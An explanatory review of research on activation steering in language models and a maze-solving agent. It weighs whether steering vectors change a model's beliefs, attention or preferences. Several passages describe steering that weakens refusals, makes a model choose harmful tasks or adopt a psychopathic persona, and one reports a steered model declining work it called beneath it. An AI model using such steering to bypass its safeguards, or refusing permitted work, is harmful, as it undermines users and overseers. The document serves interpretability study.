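The result doesn't hold on Social Chemistry 101, where models label everyday actions as bad, ok or good. There, the average effect followed meaning under all five reassignments. The difference may come from the steering setup rather than the dataset, because the researchers steered three of the four models at earlier layers and used a different strength.

On MNLI, where models decide whether one sentence follows from another, the average effect followed letters, but Qwen followed meaning under every reassignment. Qwen also favoured meaning over letters in the larger NormBank test with shuffled rows and new labels. Better understanding of the MNLI task doesn't seem to explain Qwen's result. Qwen was usually the most accurate model before steering, but Gemma was more accurate than Llama and Mistral and followed letters the most of all. Finding out whether a given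 vector follows letters therefore requires reassigning them and checking the effect.

### When multiple choice and free text disagree

Asking a model for an ordinary reply removes the letters. Gao and colleagues did this with the vectors that Panickssery's group had published for Llama 2, and had three other models score the replies from 0 to 10. People who scored a sample of the replies without knowing which were steered largely agreed with the models' scores.

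The refusal vector raised the log-odds of the refusing answer by about 3.3 in multiple choice, but it didn't increase refusals in free text. Sycophancy, by contrast, fell slightly in multiple choice and rose by 1.1 points in free text. Swapping A and B hardly changed the refusal vector's multiple-choice effect, so a vector can favour an answer regardless of its letter and still have no effect when the model has to write its own.

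Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested the same three behaviours in four models, using steering strengths chosen to do little damage to the models' general abilities. The effect on sycophancy again carried over to free text, with average scores of 1.35, 2.29 and 2.77 out of 4 under negative, zero and positive steering. Steering towards refusal again did not increase it. Hallucination (confident invention) rose slightly whichever way Raj steered, whereas Gao and colleagues had found a clear increase in the intended direction. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because nearly all of Gao and colleagues' increase came from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Raj's models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

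Personality questionnaires have a similar problem. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that vectors that shifted answers to structured questions had little visible effect on open-ended replies, perhaps because the situation described in the prompt overrode the steering.

Free text is closer to how people use these models, so it should usually count for more as evidence. But it is a cruder measure of preference, because a judge who scores a reply for sycophancy may be responding to its gushing vocabulary, and because the model never has to give up one option to get another.

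### Different vectors, same behaviour

Even perfect measurements of behaviour might not reveal what a vector changed. In the two-number model, where the first number counts for half and the second for a quarter, the honesty vector at strength 2 raised the candour score by 2.5. The perpendicular vectors (2.5, 0) and (0, 5) would each raise it by the same amount at that strength. Suppose the first number measured how much the novel's faults stood out and the second how strongly the assistant favoured candour. Then (2.5, 0) would change only salience and (0, 5) only preference, but the novelist would get the same reply with either vector.

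Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. For small changes, steering shifts the model's output scores by roughly αJv, where J is a grid of numbers recording how much each output score responds to each activation. If some other vector v₀ has no effect on the outputs, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

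Adding any amount of v₀ to the steering vector therefore leaves the outputs unchanged. In the two-number model, v₀ is (−1, 2), the vector that left the score at −1. Real networks should have many such directions if their outputs depend on far fewer independent directions than the residual stream has.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two ways of building vectors for traits such as formality and truthfulness in two models. The vectors pointed in very different directions, with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the steered texts got similar trait scores. This is weaker evidence than the algebra, since two vectors that barely affected a trait would also get similar scores. In another test, they added a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector. This hardly changed the trait scores, which are a coarse measure, but it shifted the raw scores for the next token by amounts ranging from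 about half the shift caused by steering itself to slightly more than that shift.

The algebra is also limited because J differs from prompt to prompt. If the later layers weighted the two numbers equally on another question, (0, 5) would have twice the effect of (2.5, 0). We therefore can't identify what a vector changed from its effect on one kind of question, but we can rule out some possibilities by testing it on many kinds.

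A vector can have much of another's effect without pointing in nearly the same direction. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with hundreds of others, adjusting their strengths so that all disturbed unrelated text equally. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the original had 73% of its effect, and nearly perpendicular ones had 29%. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that refusal vectors built by different methods acted through largely the same parts of the network, though they were only loosely aligned. So neither different directions nor similar behaviour is enough to show whether two vectors change the same thing.

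### A rule for evidence of preference

A steering effect should count as evidence of a changed preference only if it favours the same meaning when the options' wording, letters and order change. If it favours the letter C whatever that option says, the model has become more likely to write C, which is not a preference for "expected" behaviour.

Failing the test doesn't rule out a change of preference, because a vector can favour both a letter and an option's meaning. Suppose the model chooses between two options, and steering adds b to the log-odds of the target's meaning and t to the log-odds of its original letter. The target's log-odds then change by b + t with the original letters and by b − t with the letters swapped. If those changes are 3 and −1, then b is 1 and t is 2, so the vector mostly favours the letter but also favours the target's meaning.

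Passing the test doesn't rule out an association with a topic, since that follows meaning too. Golden Gate Claude would presumably have brought up the bridge however anyone had labelled or worded the options. Topic association is a serious rival explanation for the effects of steering on free text. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored steered replies from 0 to 4 on broad themes such as enthusiasm, on ways of expressing them such as a celebratory tone, and on specific words such as "hooray". Mean-difference vectors averaged between 2.2 and 3.2 on themes and tones, but never more than 0.41 on specific words. They seem to push models towards a subject or manner more than towards particular words.

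To test for a broader association, researchers can look for cases where it and the supposed preference would lead to different answers. Luo and colleagues paired each of 64 facts with a user who got it wrong and a user who got it right. They tested two models, Qwen and DeepSeek, with two methods of scoring fixed answers. The anti-sycophancy vector improved scores with mistaken users in all four combinations, but in all except one of the Qwen tests it lowered scores with correct users, which looks like a habit of contradicting people. When people rated free-text replies, however, DeepSeek corrected mistaken users more often without getting worse with correct ones, and Qwen barely changed.

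The equivalent test for the novelist's assistant is to send it a manuscript that really is ready for literary agents. If steering has strengthened a preference for candour, the assistant should say the book is ready. If steering has only linked manuscripts with criticism, the assistant will probably still say that the middle third drags.

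## Belief: changing what the system takes its situation to be

An assistant that criticises weak manuscripts and praises the ready ones would pass that test, but it still might not have a new preference for candour. Steering might instead have made it treat every author as an editor who asked for a blunt report. We can easily mistake a change of belief for a change of goal in people too. Someone who stops going to their favourite bakery may no longer like pastries, or may think the bakery has closed.

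The valence test doesn't distinguish a change in belief from the other explanations. Suppose a system is 40% sure that a box contains a certain thing, and otherwise expects it to be empty. If the system likes the thing, with a utility of 5, opening the box is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2. Making the system 60% sure raises that to 3. If it dislikes the thing just as much, the same change lowers the value of opening the box from −2 to −3. Amplified attention produces the same pattern. Changing a different belief can look like added value. If the system comes to think that the disliked thing is milder than it is, the value of opening the box might rise from −2 to −1.

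A belief usually affects more of a person's behaviour than a desire does. Someone who thinks a bakery has closed will tell a friend not to go, while someone who no longer likes pastries will still give the friend directions. To find out whether steering changed a system's belief, researchers can check other behaviour that depends on the same fact, ideally behaviour unrelated to getting what the system was pursuing.

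### The maze agent

Some of the best evidence comes from a neural network that moves a cartoon mouse through mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. At each step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and either moves the mouse one square or keeps it still. It has no memory of earlier steps. During training, a piece of cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. Reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the game.

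Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied what the trained network does when the cheese is not where it was during training. The mouse sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the top right corner, and sometimes to neither. In about 5,000 mazes with a fork between the cheese and the corner, the mouse reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three distances predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82% accuracy. Cheese that was close in a straight line attracted the mouse more, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to it. Since the mouse can't walk through walls, only the number of steps should matter. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the goal.

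### Subtracting the cheese

To build a "cheese vector", the researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, keeping the mouse at its starting square in the bottom left. About halfway through the network, they recorded 32,768 activations each time and took the difference:

cheese vector = h(cheese, start) − h(no cheese, start)

They then subtracted this vector at every step of the mouse's journey through that maze. At the starting square, the result is a matter of arithmetic:

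h(cheese, start) − [h(cheese, start) − h(no cheese, start)] = h(no cheese, start)

The later layers receive exactly what they would have received if the maze had no cheese, so they can't respond to the cheese. Once the mouse moves, its new position changes the activations, and the result of the subtraction may no longer match the activations from a maze without cheese, so it wasn't obvious that the subtraction would keep working.

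The network kept working with the cheese vector applied. An earlier blog post about the project, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes the effect in 100 mazes. At the fork, the median probability of turning towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly went towards the top right instead. Adding random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the cheese vector did more than disrupt the network.

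Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect, which is surprising if the vector encodes a desire for cheese. If we treat the median probabilities as those of a typical maze, subtracting the vector lowered the log-odds of going for the cheese by about 4.9. If the log-odds changed linearly with steering strength, adding the vector should have raised the probability from 0.81 to above 0.99.

The vector carried over to other mazes only when the cheese was in nearly the same place, within about two squares according to Mini and colleagues. A vector from one maze worked in a differently shaped maze with the cheese at the same position, but it did nothing in a third maze where the cheese was elsewhere. If the vector had removed the desire for cheese, moving the cheese would not have restored it.

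### Adding a path to the corner

Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, then looked for a vector that would attract the mouse to a new place. Peli Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more drawn to the top right when there was an open path to the corner. Turner edited a maze to include such a path, ran the network on both versions, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. In the original maze, the mouse often settled below the top-right corner, but adding the vector made it go all the way to the top.

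Doubling or halving the strength changed the size of the effect somewhat. Strengths of 5 and 10 did little more than a strength of 1, and a strength of 20 ruined the mouse's navigation. Subtracting the vector had almost no effect. The two vectors also worked together, so adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

The top-right vector carried over to other mazes better than the cheese vector did. A vector from one maze sent the mouse to the top-right corner of another. In a third maze, it made the mouse go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. A vector from a very small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a much larger one. Small mazes sit in the middle of the picture with extra walls around them, so the small maze's top right was probably near the large maze's centre. If so, the vector represented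 a place in the picture rather than the top right of any maze.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

The 32,768 activations form 128 grids, called channels, each of which is a rough map of the picture. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found eleven that track the cheese. Channel 55, for example, has positive numbers where the cheese is, and they move when the cheese moves.

To check that these channels affect behaviour by tracking the cheese's location, the researchers replaced their activations with activations from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's location, though the 11% suggests they also carry some other information.

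The researchers then set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this across many targets, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the direct route. In 13 × 13 mazes, this mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These are averages per move, not success rates. At 0.647 per move, the mouse has only about a 1% chance of walking ten squares without a wrong move, although it can still reach the target after making one. When a reader asked for success rates in the largest mazes, Turner roughly guessed 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right.

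Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than any of these edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The mouse also ignored some of the edited locations, especially ones far from its usual route to the top right, much as it ignores some real cheese. An agent with a false belief about the cheese's location would do the same, because it would treat the imaginary cheese like real cheese.

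### Did the mouse stop wanting the cheese or stop seeing it?

Turner called the cheese and top-right vectors "motivational vectors", and the project's first post proposed an "algebraic value-editing conjecture", which holds that adding simple vectors can deeply change traits that matter for safety, such as how nice a language model is. Turner explained the idea with a thought experiment in which we record someone's brain activity while they watch television and smell a donut, subtract their activity while they just watch television, and add the difference to their brain when they are at work. Turner predicted that they would want more donuts. But the recording is of someone smelling a donut, so the person might just think there is one in the office.

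Several readers interpreted the maze results in this second way. One was fairly sure that the agent just "stops seeing the cheese". Grietzer had already suggested something similar within the project, and Mini and colleagues write in an appendix that subtracting the vector probably removes the agent's ability to see cheese at a location.

Another reader argued that the top-right vector changes the agent's perception of the maze without changing its values. Suppose the agent's utility for ending up at a square is how far right the square is plus how far up it is, plus 10 if the cheese is there. Cheese at (3, 4) is worth 3 + 4 + 10 = 17. If the best other square the agent can reach is (9, 5), worth 14, it should go for the cheese. If the vector makes the network represent an open path to (12, 12), worth 24, the agent will head for that corner even though its utilities haven't changed.

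The two interpretations make different predictions about some of the experiments:

| Experiment | If the vector changes what the agent sees | If the vector changes what the agent wants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a cheese vector from a maze with cheese elsewhere | No effect | Less cheese-seeking | No effect |
| Add the cheese vector | Little effect, as the cheese is already visible | More cheese-seeking | Little effect |
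| Subtract the top-right vector | No effect if there is no path to remove | Less corner-seeking | No effect |
| Compare subtracting the cheese vector with removing the cheese | Same behaviour | Same behaviour | Usually the same |

The first three results favour perception over desire, at least over a general desire for cheese or for corners. The last row doesn't help decide between perception and desire, because an agent that sees the cheese but doesn't care about it will also behave as though the maze had none.

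A few results fit the perceptual interpretation less well. In at least one maze, subtracting the cheese vector and removing the cheese led to different behaviour, so Mini and colleagues treat "hides the cheese" as an approximation. In a sister network that Langosco and colleagues trained with a 6 × 6 cheese area, adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze. The reader who thought the agent stops seeing the cheese expected the subtraction to work at nearly any layer before the network starts planning its moves, but as far as Turner could remember, only one layer gave good results.

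A reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner mainly replied that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that aren't themselves motivational. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network that attracts the mouse to a target that follows the cheese. Changing where the agent thinks the cheese is would then be one way to change its motivation. Grietzer added that the different cheese channels seem to start different computations, each of which makes the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

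Turner is right that motivation has to be made of something, but the distinction between belief and motivation still matters. If you tell someone that their favourite bakery has moved across town, you redirect their trip without changing their taste for pastries. The reader also said that editing beliefs may be a good way to move a simple agent around a maze, but probably won't reliably make a clever agent with complicated plans do something like "pet all the cats in the environment". Turner agreed, and said the project was more about understanding how motivation works inside a network than about controlling advanced systems this way.

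The maze is also too simple to settle the dispute, because the agent has only one use for the cheese's location. Suppose it also had to ring a bell whenever a maze contained cheese. An agent that couldn't see the cheese would stay silent, while one that had lost interest in it would ring the bell and walk past. On the existing evidence, the cheese vector mostly hides cheese at a particular place. The top-right vector is harder to interpret, because the agent would move in similar ways whether it perceived a path to the corner that wasn't there or was directly attracted to the corner. Mini and colleagues suggest that the agent tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. Subtracting the vector in mazes that do have an open path to the corner would help test this. If the vector represents the path, the agent should then lose interest in the corner.

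### Steering as a change in prior odds

A language model has to work out what kind of text it is continuing. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose that steering changes the model's beliefs about this. They start from Bayes' rule for updating the odds of a hypothesis given evidence. The new odds are the prior odds (the odds before the evidence) multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition.

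The hypothesis here is that a "latent concept", such as a psychopathic speaker, applies to the text, and the examples in the prompt are the evidence. If the prompt contains twenty answers that a psychopath would give, a twenty-first becomes more likely. Bigelow and colleagues argue that steering changes the prior odds. They assume that the model represents each concept as a direction in its activations, nearly perpendicular to the others, and that it computes the log-odds of a concept from how far the activations extend in that direction. Adding a vector in that direction then raises the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, just as a change in the prior would.

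Writing α for steering strength and N for the number of examples, their formula is

log-odds = b + aα + γN^k

Here b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and k determine how quickly the effect of the examples grows. The exponent k is usually below 1, so each new example adds less than the one before.

Suppose, for illustration, that b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and k = 0.5. Without steering or examples, the log-odds are −4, and the model gives the psychopath's answer about 2% of the time. Sixteen examples add √16 = 4, which brings the log-odds to 0 and the rate to 50%. Steering at strength 1 adds 2, so the model needs only four examples to reach 50%. Steering at strength −1 subtracts 2, so it needs 36.

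The formula also explains why the same vector can seem weak with one prompt and powerful with another. In this example, with no examples in the prompt, steering raises the probability of the psychopath's answer from 2% to 12%. With nine examples, the same vector raises the log-odds from −1 to 1, which takes the probability from 27% to 73%.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and a belief that life has no meaning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B between 0 and 128 answers that fitted the persona, then asked whether it would make various statements. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that only favoured the word "Yes" would not have made the model's answers fit the persona better overall. For each persona, they fitted the four constants to the model's average answers, then predicted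 its answers at steering strengths left out of the fitting.

The predictions and the real answers had a correlation of 0.98. This was partly easy to achieve, because the model adopts these personas quickly and many of the averages are close to 100%. Predicting how many examples the model would need to reach 50% is a harder test, and the formula's correlation there was 0.97. The figure was the same for Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The formula stopped working when steering was very strong, because the model's answers drifted towards 50% however many examples the prompt contained. Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini, another small model.

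### Does the model just expect different answers?

These results suggest that a steered model may give answers that seem to reflect new values only because it represents the conversation as one where such answers are expected. A few dozen examples in a prompt can have much the same effect as a steering vector, and few people would say that the examples gave the model new values. Many steering vectors also come from prompts that describe a character or a situation, and may represent only that character or situation.

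But the formula's success is weak evidence for this explanation, because it can also describe a change of preference. Log-odds are utility gaps in the Bradley–Terry model, so we could call b the original gap and aα the utility that steering adds, and every prediction would be the same. Bigelow and colleagues also don't measure belief separately. They assume that the probability of the persona's answer equals the model's belief in the persona, so their only evidence for the belief is the answers it is supposed to explain.

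In another experiment, they gave the model financial news sentences to label as positive, neutral or negative, along with examples that consistently used the wrong labels. They built a vector from the difference between the usual labels and the switched ones, and the formula fitted again, with a correlation of 0.96. The model was learning an odd convention, and nobody would call that a change of values. So changes in expectation can follow the formula, but the experiment doesn't show whether changes in values would too.

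The belief explanation also risks becoming impossible to refute. A language model gives a fairly high probability to whatever it writes, so one can always say that it "expected" the text. An assistant that valued honesty would also expect honest answers from itself. The belief explanation is a useful alternative only if it predicts something besides the steered behaviour.

If steering makes a model more candid by changing its belief about who the user is, that belief should also affect what the model writes when it is asked to produce the user's next message. Suppose the steered assistant tells a novelist that the middle third of the book drags, and researchers then have the model write the novelist's reply. If the model has mistaken the novelist for an editor who wanted a tough report, the reply should be businesslike. If it writes a hurt reply from a nervous first-time author, a mistake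 about who is asking probably doesn't explain its candour.

Even if the belief explanation is right, steering may still change the system's values. Hiding the cheese gives the maze agent false information but leaves its goals as they were. But making a language model treat a psychopathic speaker as likely lets that speaker's goals shape what the model writes. The model might then give the advice such a person would give while representing every fact about the user correctly. Those goals may belong to the model or only to a persona, but in either case correcting the model's beliefs about the user wouldn't remove them.

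## Preference: changing which options are chosen

Steering may change what a system chooses even when the system has its facts right. Someone who knows the bakery is open but walks past it to the fruit stall prefers fruit, at least that morning. Researchers usually look for a system's preferences in the same way, by recording which of two options it chooses. This method assumes nothing about what produces the choice.

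Some work on steering uses "preference" in a different sense. *Why Steering Works* uses it for a model's tendency towards whatever concept a vector promotes, and "utility" for whether the output is still coherent and does the task. In that sense, a model that brings up weddings more often has a stronger preference for weddings, even if it never has to choose between options.

### What forced choices can show

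Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Utilities can describe such choices only if the choices are consistent. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three numbers can represent its preferences. These cycles were rarer in more capable models, and their probability was below 1% in the largest ones. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models also named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

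The most disturbing results concerned human lives. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve that gives the utility of saving N lives there:

U(N) = a ln N + b

They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. If a were 1 for both countries, b would have to be higher for Japan by ln 10, or about 2.3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4o would then choose one Japanese life over one American life 91% of the time.

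Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries on a scale from preferring one to preferring the other. When the scale had four points and no midpoint, the model favoured some countries. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", it picked the midpoint for every pair. *Mind the Gap* (2026) similarly allowed 24 models to answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that a model's ranking of countries also changes with its deployment context.

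The midpoint result doesn't prove that GPT-4o has no preference between countries. A model with no preference should split its forced choices about evenly, and GPT-4o didn't. It may also have learned to say that all lives are equal, much as a biased employer may sincerely say that nationality doesn't matter. But a slight preference that only decides otherwise even choices is a poor basis for saying that a model values one life as much as ten others. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and didn't recalculate the exchange rates, so the ten-to-one figure could still describe GPT-4o's forced choices correctly. Steering experiments should include pairs where the unsteered model has a clear favourite, because otherwise a vector may only change how the model breaks ties.

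A model may not work harder for an outcome it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other models then judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. They favoured the entry written for a high-utility outcome, the kind the model had chosen, 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work. Entries did get worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful, so the models weren't completely ignoring the sponsor. A vector that changes a model's choices may likewise not change how hard it works for what it chooses.

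### A vector fitted to choices

Gilg and colleagues made the choices less hypothetical by using tasks instead of states of the world. The model sees two tasks and must choose one to complete, beginning its reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:". The 6,000 tasks came from five collections, including real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Gemma-3-27B, an openly available Google model, ranked storytelling near the top and requests for help with bribery or false advertising near the bottom. These rankings seem stable. An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reports that the utilities were measured three more times and had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones.

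The researchers then had the model read each task alone, with no second task and no mention of choosing, and recorded its activations at the token that closes the user's message. They used these activations to fit a linear probe, a weighted sum that predicts some quantity:

predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The scoring rule in the two-number model has the same form. Gilg and colleagues fitted the weights on 4,000 tasks, used another 1,000 to tune the fitting procedure, and kept the last 1,000 for testing. Because w is as long as the residual stream, they could also use it as a steering vector, which they call the preference vector.

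On the test tasks, the predicted and measured utilities had a correlation of 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model. But Gemma's utilities are high for mathematics and low for harmful requests, so a probe that only detected the topic would also do well. To check for this, the researchers sorted the tasks into 14 topics, fitted the probe on 13 and tested it on the one left out. The correlations were still 0.834 in Gemma and 0.872 in Qwen.

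They also fitted a probe to the output of a text encoder, a network that turns a passage into numbers representing its content. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the models' own activations, especially on unfamiliar topics. The earlier write-up used a very small encoder, which reached 0.35 on unfamiliar topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma's activations. A reader objected that this was unfair, and a much larger encoder came close to the 0.63 that the researchers had obtained from Gemma's activations before its training as an assistant. So a task's content predicts much of whether Gemma will choose it, but the trained assistant's activations predict more.

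### Changing the taste and keeping the task

Changing the model's tastes while keeping the tasks the same is a better way to separate preference from content. Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to the prompt. For tasks about the topic of the added sentence, changes in the probe's score correlated at about 0.95 with changes in how often the model chose the task.

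The probe's scores for cheese tasks moved with the choices, rising when the prompt expressed love of cheese and falling when it expressed hatred. This counts against the idea that the probe measures salience, because both prompts make cheese salient and so should both have raised the scores.

Some prompts gave the model conflicting preferences. For example, a model might read that it loves cheese and finds mathematics tedious, and then face a mathematics problem about cheese. It has to weigh the two preferences without being told which matters more. Across 48 such prompts, changes in the probe's output still had a correlation of 0.88 with changes in the model's choices.

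The most delicate test used two versions of a ten-sentence biography that differed in only one sentence. For example, one version said that the person was fascinated by TED talks on AI, and the other said that they found such talks painfully dull. The test compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. The task that matched the changed sentence came first in 36 of 40 comparisons with Gemma and 26 of 28 with Qwen.

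These tests show that the probe tracks tastes as well as topics. But the model may only be representing someone else's preferences, with something like "this task suits the person in the prompt". Gilg and colleagues are looking for an evaluative representation, one that encodes how favourable a thing is to the model itself. They expect it to predict preferences, to change when the preferences change, and to influence choices. The probe's scores can't establish that the representation influences choices, so the researchers turned to steering.

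### Steering the choice

The researchers added the preference vector to the activations over one task's words and subtracted it from the activations over the other's. They did this at layer 23 of Gemma's 62 layers, using 150 pairs of tasks in both orders. They measured steering strength as a percentage of the average length of the residual stream vector. Gemma chose the steered task about 1% of the time at −6% and about 99% of the time at 6%, a swing that random vectors did not produce. The two figures reflect one result, because steering one task at −6% is the same as steering the other at 6%.

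The researchers chose this range of strengths after seeing some of the results, and the model's replies became less coherent beyond it. Choosing the range this way is unlikely to explain such a large effect. The earlier write-up reported a much smaller effect, about 17%, on pairs where the model didn't already choose consistently, probably because its probe came from too late a layer, layer 31. In the later experiments, steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26.

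An association between the vector and an answer letter doesn't explain the result well. The vector came from tasks shown to the model one at a time, without letters, and any pull towards "A" would cancel out when the tasks swapped places. Another experiment suggests that steering acts before the model's choice is fixed. The researchers took activations at the end of the user's message in one prompt and copied them into a prompt with the tasks in reverse order. This often flipped the choice, but mainly at layers 28 to 34, after the layers where steering works best.

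### The valence test

Steering a model towards something it dislikes can show whether the steering adds value to that thing or only amplifies the model's attention to it. The harmful tasks can be used for this test. Assistants usually refuse them even when no other task is available, so it's reasonable to give them negative utility.

Suppose a harmful task has a utility of −2 and an ordinary task has a utility of 2, and the model chooses the harmful one about 2% of the time. If steering multiplied the harmful task's utility by 1.5 and halved the ordinary task's, the utilities would become −3 and 1. The gap would still be 4, so the model would still choose the harmful task about 2% of the time. If steering instead added 4 to the harmful task's utility and subtracted 4 from the ordinary task's, the utilities would become 2 and −2, and the model would choose the harmful task about 98% of the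 time. Gilg and colleagues found that the vector controlled choices between harmful and harmless tasks about as strongly as it controlled other choices, which is what we would expect if steering adds to and subtracts from utilities.

In that experiment, the model might have chosen the harmful task only because subtracting the vector made the other task repellent. So the researchers also steered only one of the two tasks. The effect was weaker, but adding the vector to a harmful task still made the model choose it more often, and subtracting the vector had a similar effect in the opposite direction. If adding the vector had only amplified the model's attention to the harmful task, the model should have chosen it even less often. The same vector can also weaken the model's refusals more generally.

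When both tasks in a pair were harmless, subtracting the vector from one made the model avoid it almost completely, but adding the vector made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. If steering simply changed a task's utility, the two effects would be the same size. From an even choice, adding 2 to the utility would raise the probability of choosing the task to 88%, and subtracting 2 would lower it to 12%. Gilg and colleagues suggest that harmless tasks are already close to the highest value the model gives anything. The vector could also encode whether a task is acceptable, rather than how much the model wants to do it. Adding it would then affect the model's choices much more when a task is unacceptable than when it is already acceptable.

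### Did the steered task just stand out?

The valence test can't rule out prominence alone as the explanation, because the model may choose a task that stands out even if it dislikes that task. A reader of the earlier write-up raised a similar worry, that the vector might mark text as the likely focus of what comes next. The reply was that the probe learned from tasks the model had read one at a time, with no choice to make. This is a good answer about where the vector came from, but adding the vector to one of two tasks might still single that task out. In the later paper, Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation involving a task's salience in context.

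Some of their results are hard to explain by prominence. When they steered the model on open-ended prompts, with no second task competing for attention, its stated willingness to help rose from 0 out of 10 to 12 out of 10. It also began to decline work that it described as beneath it, which would be unexpected if steering had made it like its tasks more.

The earlier write-up contains a result that fits prominence better. Adding the vector to a task's words shifted choices between two tasks, but had no noticeable effect on how the model rated a single task. The ratings moved only when the researchers steered at the start of the model's reply or while it was writing. If the vector had made the task more attractive, its rating should have risen. A vector that only made one task stand out from another would have no effect on a task rated alone. The steering in that write-up was weak, so the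 rating test is worth repeating at layer 23. The choose-or-reject check would also help, for example by asking the steered model which of the two tasks it would rather hand to someone else.

### Removing the vector, and a model that would not steer

If Gemma normally uses the preference vector to choose, removing it should disrupt its choices. Gilg and colleagues deleted the part of the activations that lay along the vector and offered the same pairs again. The model made the same choice in 98 to 99% of pairs. Deleting a random direction changed more choices, and the model then made the same choice in about 75 to 96% of pairs.

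Their preferred explanation is that the model spreads the work of choosing over many directions. They also say that deleting one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, but this is hard to reconcile with the effect of the random deletions. Either way, the vector can change the model's choices even though the model doesn't need it to choose. This weakens the claim that the vector plays a causal role when the model chooses without steering.

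Other directions also carry information about preferences. After Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from the recorded activations, they could fit a new probe that predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics, but its accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar ones. The original vector therefore seems to be the most general of several. The researchers claim only that such a direction exists, not that it is unique.

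Steering failed on Qwen-3.5-122B, even though the probe predicted that model's utilities better than Gemma's. At the best layer, steering changed the probability of choosing a task by about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much higher strengths did not consistently increase the effect. The trial used only ten pairs of tasks. Steering may have failed because Qwen sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, which could make a single added vector less effective. Still, the result shows that researchers can easily read information about a model's preferences from its activations without being able to use it to change the model's choices.

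### Wanting a task or agreeing to it

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, although the researchers fitted it to choices between tasks. They tested the probe on 500 true and 500 false statements that the models could tell apart. Some were presented as things a user asked the model to say, and some as answers already written for it. In Gemma, the average scores of the true and false statements were 1.9 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a true statement will outscore a false one about 91% of the time.

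This may just reflect a preference for saying true things, which an honest assistant ought to have. The order reverses when the prompt describes a compulsive liar, so the vector doesn't simply detect truth. But it could encode agreement, in which case the liar is agreeing with falsehoods.

Evidence from another model makes this a serious possibility. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements on subjects such as abortion. They then found the direction along which its activations varied most. The activations' position along this direction correlated with the model's verdict at 0.89. Adding the direction as a steering vector also changed whether the model classed news headlines as positive or negative. When the model had to pick one of two words, steering affected its choice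 between pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana".

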